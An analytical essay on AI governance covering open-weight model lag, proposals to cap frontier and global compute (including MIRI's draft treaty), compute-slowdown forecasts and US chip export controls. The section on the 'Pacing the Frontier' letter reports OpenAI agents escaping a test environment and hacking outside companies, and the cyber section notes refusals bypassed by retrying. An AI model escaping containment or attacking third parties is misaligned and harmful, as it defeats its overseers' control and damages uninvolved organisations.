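The best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, by the latest measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts from public release dates, so the true lag is longer if companies had equally good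 models privately before releasing them.

Other measurements show open models lagging further behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up when the difference between its score and a closed model's is no longer statistically significant. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the average rises to six months. Developers of open models may also optimise more aggressively for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

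The lag in hacking ability matters more for safety than the average lag over all tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it with 70 short tasks and with simulated attacks on whole computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for the successor, GLM-5.3, in October 2026, so it isn't clear that the lag in hacking is still shrinking.

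The open models were also cheap and had almost no safeguards. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models always solved. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to a 1.7-fold lead, and a ten-month lag to a lead of about 6-fold. The tenfold lead in the example is therefore larger than either lag implies. If open-weight developers kept their present pace, they would catch up with a frozen closed frontier in months rather than a year. They might slow down, however, because part of their progress comes from copying the companies that the freeze would stop.

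### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers asked for the means to slow the frontier. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures according to Willison (2026), including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

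A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He later said on a podcast that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the company said it expects that the world will need to pace AI at some point and hopes to contribute to work led by the American government.

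The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is the two-developer example from the leader's point of view. Any company that stops alone gives up its lead, and the world gains only the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. An agreement among the leading American companies would stop the nearest rivals too, but not the open-weight developers a few months behind them.

Just before the letter appeared, the industry had been arguing about those developers, and many companies had signed another open letter defending open-weight models. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign it but published its own position three days later. In it, chief executive Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A crackdown on distillation would slow the baseline without limiting anyone's chips and would make a pause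 at the frontier last longer.

### A frontier cap in detail

About a week after the letter, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for how the United States could act on its own. It starts with a stopgap pause, which the government could enforce by requiring frontier companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. It then offers two more durable rules and recommends choosing one.

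One proposed rule would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute on inference for outside customers, which would keep revenue coming in, and at least 25 percent on safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check this split. Companies could not train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because either would let inference for customers contribute to making models more capable.

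Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results of everything they ran on the safety share of their compute, and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for it alone but share the benefit with its competitors. AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the system worked. Publication would make it harder to slow the baseline, because any capability insights from the safety research would become available to everyone. In its modelling, AI Futures Project assumes that these spillovers have the same effect as spending another 5 percent of compute on capabilities.

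OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute on research and development, so a drop to these shares of 5 to 10 percent would at first be a five- to tenfold reduction. But a fixed share provides more compute as the company's total stock grows. If a company's chips tripled every year, its capability research would regain its original compute after 1.5 to 2.1 years. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, this would take four to almost six years. AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as auditors measured the models' capabilities, but a share of 5 percent leaves little to cut. A baseline cap that slowed the growth of the stock would therefore keep this frontier cap effective for much longer.

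The alternative rule would let companies use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. It targets the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Compared with the compute shares, it would allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. The public would also probably get each model before the company could use it for its own research.

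If the rule applied only to American companies, however, their rivals could use newer models. The best open-weight model is about as good as a three-month-old closed one, so a laboratory in China could download, for free, a better research assistant than the leading American companies were allowed to use. The disadvantage would be somewhat smaller than the six-month gap between nine months and three, because companies finish training a model before they release it.

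AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If China took a year to close a gap of 4 to 8 months, it would be moving at between a third and two thirds of its present pace. That range includes the half-speed follower in the example above, which took 4.2 years to arrive instead of 2.1.

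The estimate of a year is informal and covers only the time until China catches up. AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if China were about to overtake it. It therefore thinks domestic limits can gain at most a year or so unless China also regulates, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. It also argues that a pause could leave the United States with a larger lead if companies used the time to improve security, because China could otherwise steal superhuman systems soon after American companies built them.

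### After the limits end

In the example of the two developers, suppose the government lifts the freeze on the leader after one year, when chips and algorithms have improved 9-fold. If the leader can use all of this improvement at once, it jumps to 9 × 10^27 FLOP and reaches the dangerous level about two and a half weeks later, at almost the same time as it would have without a freeze. If it has to resume at the old rate from where it stopped, it reaches that level 2.05 years after the freeze began, just ahead of the follower.

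If the government instead slows both developers to 2.25-fold growth for a year, the leader has 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP when the limit ends. It then needs another 0.7 years at the old growth rate, so the policy gains about seven and a half months. This gain is safer than the one from the freeze if the limit kept the extra chips from being made and the extra methods from being developed.

### What safety research loses

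Under a frontier cap, safety researchers wait longer for stronger models to study. They may have plenty of compute in the meantime, especially under a rule like the 25 percent minimum. Some safety work needs a lot of it, both for experiments and for monitoring AI systems as they run. But AI Futures Project considers the timing a weakness of its own compute shares, because most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak and less helpful for the research.

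A cap on public release would hinder safety researchers less than a cap on training. Stein-Perlman argues that researchers could get most of the benefit of stronger models without wide deployment if developers shared the models with them. A release cap would also leave outsiders with fewer outputs to distil, though developers would still learn from each training run.

Under a baseline cap, stronger models continue to appear, but more slowly. In the example, the step from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP takes 2.8 years instead of 1.05, so researchers have more time with each model. But they lose cheap compute. Academics and small nonprofits would probably suffer most, since they rent chips at market prices and can't outbid a company with billions in revenue. Some of them also depend on open-weight models, because certain experiments require access to a model's parameters. AISI's Model Transparency team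 does some of this work. A government that rationed chips could reserve some for safety research outside the companies.

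## Limits on compute

A law could limit the size of any single training run, the number of chips that anyone may hold without monitoring, the number of chips that factories make each year, or the performance of new chips. Most draft treaties rely on a ceiling for training runs, which is fairly easy to define and lets people keep using the AI they already have. But a ceiling doesn't stop chips from accumulating, so a treaty meant to keep the overhang small has to limit something else as well.

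### Four things a law can limit

Suppose again that governments ban training runs above some size for four years, and that the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise triple each year. The table shows how much the overhang grows with the ban alone and with one more limit added.

| Limits in force | Stock after four years | Growth of the overhang, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 81-fold | 1.9 |
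| Training runs and unmonitored holdings | 81-fold, nearly all of it in known places | 1.9 |
| Training runs and the performance of new chips | About 28-fold | 1.5 |
| Training runs and yearly production, held at its 2025 level | 3.7-fold | 0.6 |

A limit on unmonitored holdings doesn't reduce the stock of chips, but it controls who can use them. If every large group of chips has to be in a declared data centre, a company or a criminal group can't quietly assemble enough for a banned run. The governments that host the data centres could still carry one out, so the overhang remains under their control.

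Holding production at its 2025 level would add about 13 million H100-equivalents a year to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. A quota would have to count computing capacity rather than chips, because some chips are much faster than others. It would also leave an overhang of unused factory capacity, since existing factories could return to full output much faster than anyone could build new ones. But without a ceiling on training runs, the quota would create hardly any overhang in training compute, because developers could use every chip they got.

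Limiting chip performance has a smaller effect. If AI chips stopped getting about 30 percent more cost-effective each year and buyers kept increasing their spending as before, the stock of compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of threefold. Engineers might also keep improving designs on paper and put them into production once the limit ended. The limit would make secret data centres easier to find, though, because less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work.

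### The MIRI draft agreement

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that addresses all four. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that companies are on course to build AI far beyond human abilities before anyone knows how to control it, and that human extinction is a plausible result.

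Countries that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means. They would also give up activities that bring it materially closer, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The agreement has no end date. Its drafters think the halt might have to last for decades, for example until alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has had years of demonstrated success.

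The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement would last until the next-closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. The two countries would form the Executive Council, which could add members and would decide by consensus, so either could block a change. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose new thresholds. Including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, is diplomatically awkward. The draft's commentary suggests copying the nuclear safeguards arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

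#### The training thresholds

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of a finished model would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because people have already downloaded many large models and nobody can take them back. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

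The main ceiling is one five-hundredth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4 and about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms could reduce that amount.

In a well-run cluster, an H100 might do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 percent of its peak. At that speed, the thresholds correspond to the following training times.

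| Cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | About 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

MIRI's own estimate for 16 H100s is less reassuring. It assumes the chips use 8-bit numbers, which speeds up calculation, and run at half their peak speed. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues call the two-year run "somewhat impractical" for a violator, and it probably is, since the methods would be out of date by the end.

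The limit on further training would be much easier to break. On MIRI's assumptions, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could download a strong open-weight model and train it past the legal limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

#### Rules for chips

The agreement would allow clusters with the computing power of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every more powerful cluster and bring it into a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and three in one building would exceed it. Chips in different places would also count as one cluster if very fast connections linked them or if they worked on the same job.

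Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.

Better algorithms would quickly undermine this threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Keeping the same margin of safety would mean shrinking the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. They therefore also want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient.

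Chip factories could keep operating only if the technical body could track every AI chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. Sales of chips between members would normally get approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a chip lasts only a few years, but a factory can keep making chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. Non-members could normally buy neither chips nor chipmaking equipment.

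The Executive Council could also limit total yearly production of AI chips, allowing enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. This provision would do the most to limit the world's supply, but it is optional and does not set a figure.

The draft aims to limit chip performance by restricting research on better AI chips and manufacturing methods. It sets no maximum speed for chips on sale, so factories could apparently keep making the best design that existed when the agreement began. The technical body could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth than inference, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but would be little use for training until someone rewired it.

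#### Changing the thresholds

The technical body would test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of compute could achieve, and would propose new thresholds based on the results. In urgent cases, its director-general could change the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

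The United States and China would therefore both have to agree to permanently loosen the limits, which protects the agreement from commercial pressure. They would also both have to agree to tighten them, so if algorithms kept improving despite the research ban and the two countries disagreed about how to respond, the old threshold would stay in force and allow more capable models every year.

#### The overhang that remains

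Under this agreement, the data centres would stay in place and keep running existing models. A government that took over a site with 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months. Grok 4's training compute is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the ceiling, a factor of about 500, so the agreement would have an overhang of that size from the first day.

Scher and colleagues considered closing the chip factories and destroying existing chips, after which a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of current AI and because they think monitoring can work. To stop a country from leaving with its hardware, their draft agreement requires a year's notice, during which the country must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. They admit that this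 rule is hard to enforce, because a country can leave and accept the sanctions, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The choice to leave inference mostly alone also depends on how capable existing models are. According to the draft's August 2025 commentary, running them didn't obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Once a model can automate a large part of AI research, inspectors have to find out what it is being used for, which is much harder than detecting a training run.

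### Three other proposals

#### Miotti's treaty

Before the MIRI draft, Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed the same 10^24 ceiling in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The cap applies to the compute used to develop any one system, not to the world's total computing power, as the title suggests. Countries would have to report where their large concentrations of hardware were, but could let them grow.

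Developers using between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety regulations. A single H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so this rule would cover far more people than MIRI's monitoring would. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however much compute it used.

Miotti's ban covers possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. GPT-4, which was already on sale, was well above the ceiling, so companies would presumably have had to withdraw it, whereas the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models. A ban like Miotti's would probably also slow the growth of the chip stock, because selling access to large models helps pay for new chips.

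Member countries would review the ceiling at least once a year, and Miotti expects it would have to come down as algorithms improve. An international agency could eventually lift it if there were compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

Miotti's definition counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. It would need to be changed, because a developer that trained with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers could argue that the ceiling didn't apply. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

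#### A ceiling that rises slowly

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from March 2023, proposes that the largest permitted training run should grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. That is 58 percent a year, or a hundredfold per decade. The ceiling starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022:

*log₁₀(ceiling) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)*

The limit on training compute would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, about 1/80 of what was used to train Grok 4. According to the post, GPT-4 would have become legal in 2029 and Grok 4 in the mid-2030s.

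The post presents the ceiling as a shared target, like the Paris Agreement's limit of 2°C on global warming, and doesn't specify which policies would achieve it. It fixes the starting year at 2022 so that countries can't get a higher ceiling by delaying the negotiations. A commenter objected that few would accept a ceiling below GPT-4, because everyone except OpenAI would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. The reply was that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let some countries keep the weapons they already had.

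The target is stricter than it looks because it limits something close to effective compute. If a major new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the post multiplies the counted compute by that factor. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and all of this improvement counted, the permitted physical compute would have to shrink by almost half each year. The 2026 ceiling would then allow only about 8 × 10^22 physical FLOP, less than a tenth of the MIRI ceiling. The post's own date for GPT-4 does not include this adjustment.

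Someone would also have to measure the factor for each innovation. One reader suggested using a basket of benchmarks, and another compared this to how economists measure inflation with a basket of goods.

A different commenter wanted the ceiling to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, so that the overhang would gradually close. The proposed ceiling does rise faster, doubling every 18 months, but this comparison leaves out spending. As long as the world's stock of AI compute triples every year, the gap between the stock and the permitted run nearly doubles every year, even before any adjustment for algorithms. Avoiding a growing overhang would therefore require a limit on chip supply as well as the ceiling.

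#### Caps on training and inference

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would also cap inference by any one AI system at 10^20 operations a second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations a second.

The inference cap corresponds to 100,000 H100s running at full capacity in one connected system. If a copy of a model can run on eight chips, which is one guess for GPT-4, 12,500 copies could legally work together. The cap would still rule out a system that used most of the world's chips at once. It doesn't limit how many systems run at the same time, and the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents installed by the end of 2025 could run 120 to 160 systems of the maximum size.

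The essay's *Appendixes* explain how to count training compute. The count for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so a developer couldn't get around the ceiling by distilling a banned model into a smaller one. But if developers train several models and keep only one, the compute spent on the others doesn't count, so they could go on spending most of their research compute on experiments, as they do now.

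Aguirre would have the United States first ask companies to stop any run above the ceiling, then introduce domestic licensing, and then seek an agreement with China and other chipmaking countries. A new international agency could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. He acknowledges that cheaper hardware would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules. He also cites a finding that the compute needed for image recognition of a given quality has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a compute cap wouldn't stay useful for long if the same were true of the most capable AI.

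In March 2025, Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which was more compute than had been used to train any system at the time. Grok 4 came within a factor of two of it later that year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest runs would have passed the ceiling by mid-2026, so it would probably now block the leading developers' largest runs.

#### Which proposals limit the baseline

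| Proposal | Ceiling on one model | Other limits on compute | How the ceiling changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | None | Yearly review, probably downward |
| *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, adjusted for algorithms | None | Up 58 percent a year |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 operations a second for running one system | An international agency lowers or raises it |
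| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, an optional production quota, no research on better chips | The United States and China must both agree |

Aguirre's caps would limit only the frontier, because only a handful of companies can train or run models that large. A ceiling near 10^24 FLOP is much lower. A cloud customer could already rent enough chips for a run that size in 2025, so the ceiling would also limit the open-weight developers who follow the leaders. But everyone would still get more chips each year for runs below the ceiling.

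Of the four, only the MIRI agreement also limits the baseline, by restricting research on chips and algorithms and by allowing a production quota. Without the quota, its limits on chips would be fairly weak, since factories could make as many chips of existing designs as monitored data centres would buy.

### How much slower compute growth slows AI

A limit on chip supply is worthwhile only if capability growth depends heavily on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50 percent reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The time horizon of leading AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to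 2025.

#### The model

The model has two equations:

*Y = F(A × C)*

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

In the first equation, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve, where *E* is the compute researchers spend on experiments, *λ* measures how much additional experimental compute helps, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

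Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E^λ / A^β*. This ratio can settle at a constant value only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run:

*growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E*

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's total research compute, *R*. *C* and *E* therefore grow at the same rate as *R*, and the first equation gives:

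*growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R*

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates. Since *λ/β* is also constant, *ε* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

These growth rates are logarithmic. If a developer's compute slowed from growing fourfold a year to twofold, its growth rate would halve, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

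#### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *ε* is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line for models that share algorithms. The slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores.

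A single slope, fitted to all 30 data points with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta had trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text and the larger ones needed more. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

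The line covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. The result concerns only the link between training compute and the time horizon. The assumption that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute remains untested, and it matters more for a limit on chips.

#### The projected delays

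The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported in the press in 2025. Under these projections, OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. For the same reason, a limit on chips delays a capability longer if AI is further from reaching it when the limit starts.

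The equations also imply that a law's effect depends on which kind of compute it limits. Under a training-run ceiling, *C* stops growing but *E* does not, so researchers keep finding better algorithms. Suppose that training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, as the paper estimates. Algorithms then account for 44 percent of the growth in effective compute, and the ceiling would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about 16.

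If governments slowed the growth of everyone's research compute from threefold to 1.4-fold a year, the doubling time would become about 23 months. If they froze research compute altogether, algorithms would improve more and more slowly, because ideas would get harder to find and no extra chips would make up for it. With *β* = 1, an efficiency that used to triple every year would grow only 5.4-fold in four years instead of 81-fold. (It would grow about 10-fold with *β* = 0.5 and about 3-fold with *β* = 2.) In this model, a freeze on chips would therefore also achieve much of what a limit on algorithms would.

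#### The assumption about labour

These results depend on the assumption that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster without more chips. They consider the forecast valid at most until such an explosion begins.

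In an appendix, they add researchers' labour to the second equation. If labour and compute slow down together, the earlier result still holds. That could easily happen with human researchers, because the same investment pays for staff and chips. It is less likely with AI researchers. If better models did more useful research on the same hardware, labour could keep growing without more chips, and algorithms would improve faster than the simple model predicts.

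#### The forecast and later measurements

Whitfill and colleagues published their forecast in November 2025, and time horizons have since grown even faster than the no-slowdown trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 3.6 hours. Doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by March 2026. That month, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours, though it warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working month (about 160 hours) in the spring of 2027, compared with 2029 under the old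 trend and 2033 under the slowdown forecast.

These measurements weaken the argument for proportionality, because Whitfill and colleagues derived it from the constant growth rate of time horizons. They don't test the predicted slowdown, which wasn't due to start until about 2028. The model could still be right if the developers' research compute had also begun to grow faster. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, which gives no clear sign of this, though companies publish little about their experiments. If something other than compute caused time horizons to grow faster, a limit on chips would delay AI by less than the model predicts.

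## What chip export controls and data-centre pauses show

No government has capped the world's compute. But since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy advanced AI chips, and a growing number of American states, cities and counties have paused the construction of data centres. Either policy could shrink the total supply of compute or move it elsewhere. So far they seem mostly to have moved it, though American controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit Chinese production.

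### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It defined an advanced chip partly by how fast the chip exchanged data with others, so Nvidia made a version of the H100 with slower connections, the H800, which China could still buy. In October 2023, the department switched to performance density, which relates computing power to a chip's area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, it wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Nvidia then designed the H20. China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of these before the United States restricted them too, in April 2025. (It lifted that restriction in July, after which China limited H20 imports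 itself.)

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide limit. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every destination, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners and a cap on chip imports for many other countries. The rule would not have limited how many chips factories could make. It never took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw it.

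In January 2026, the United States loosened its controls on the H200, an older chip with the same computing speed as the H100, allowing Nvidia to apply case by case to sell it to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales must not reduce the supply to American customers, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers buy for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which then face a 25 percent tariff. Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including customer screening. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, exporters must also certify how well the chips are protected against theft.

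*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* estimates that the cap would allow China about 900,000 H200-equivalents. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that Nvidia had delivered none because the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government.

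Several large internet companies later got about 10,000 chips each, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, that would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips. Another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. For much of 2026, then, the Chinese government was a bigger obstacle to these sales than the American one.

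Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The latest American rule, which the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this limit is equivalent to 758 H100s. In a well-run cluster, that many chips would take about 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It doesn't cover renting from data centres inside the United States.

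Courts may not uphold the whole rule. The department had earlier advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. WilmerHale (2026) points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* that the department had supported a bill to give it the authority to regulate this. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not done so by May.

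### Whether the controls shrink supply

The chips that China can't buy mostly go to other customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because so many other buyers are waiting. If she is right, the rule changes who gets the chips but barely changes how many are sold. Newly sold computing capacity worldwide has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year under the controls. Since most AI chips go to the United States, the controls probably give the frontier developers more compute than they would otherwise have.

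Controls on equipment and components work differently, by keeping factories from making chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is likely to ship. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, which manufactures for Huawei, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

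Huawei's main constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies a chip with data. About 430,000 of its 2026 chips depend on a stockpile of Samsung memory and on memory smuggled in 2025. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's entire domestic supply would raise this to only about 11 percent. Chinese factories would almost certainly make more AI chips if they could buy the equipment freely, so the equipment controls probably lower the world total, though nobody has measured by how much.

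### China's compute and the smuggling estimates

China has obtained about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, including its own chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of how much compute Chinese companies can use. The first, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, adds up legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access. The second, 2.8 million, is based on how many chips Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do. The two analysts who made the estimates didn't share their results until they had finished, but ChinaTalk says both could be wrong by similar amounts.

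Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to reach the median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI first collects indictments and news reports about chips that left the legal supply chain, which together describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that figure. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appears to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch AI then assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, adjusts for allegations that may be false, and gets a median of 530,000.

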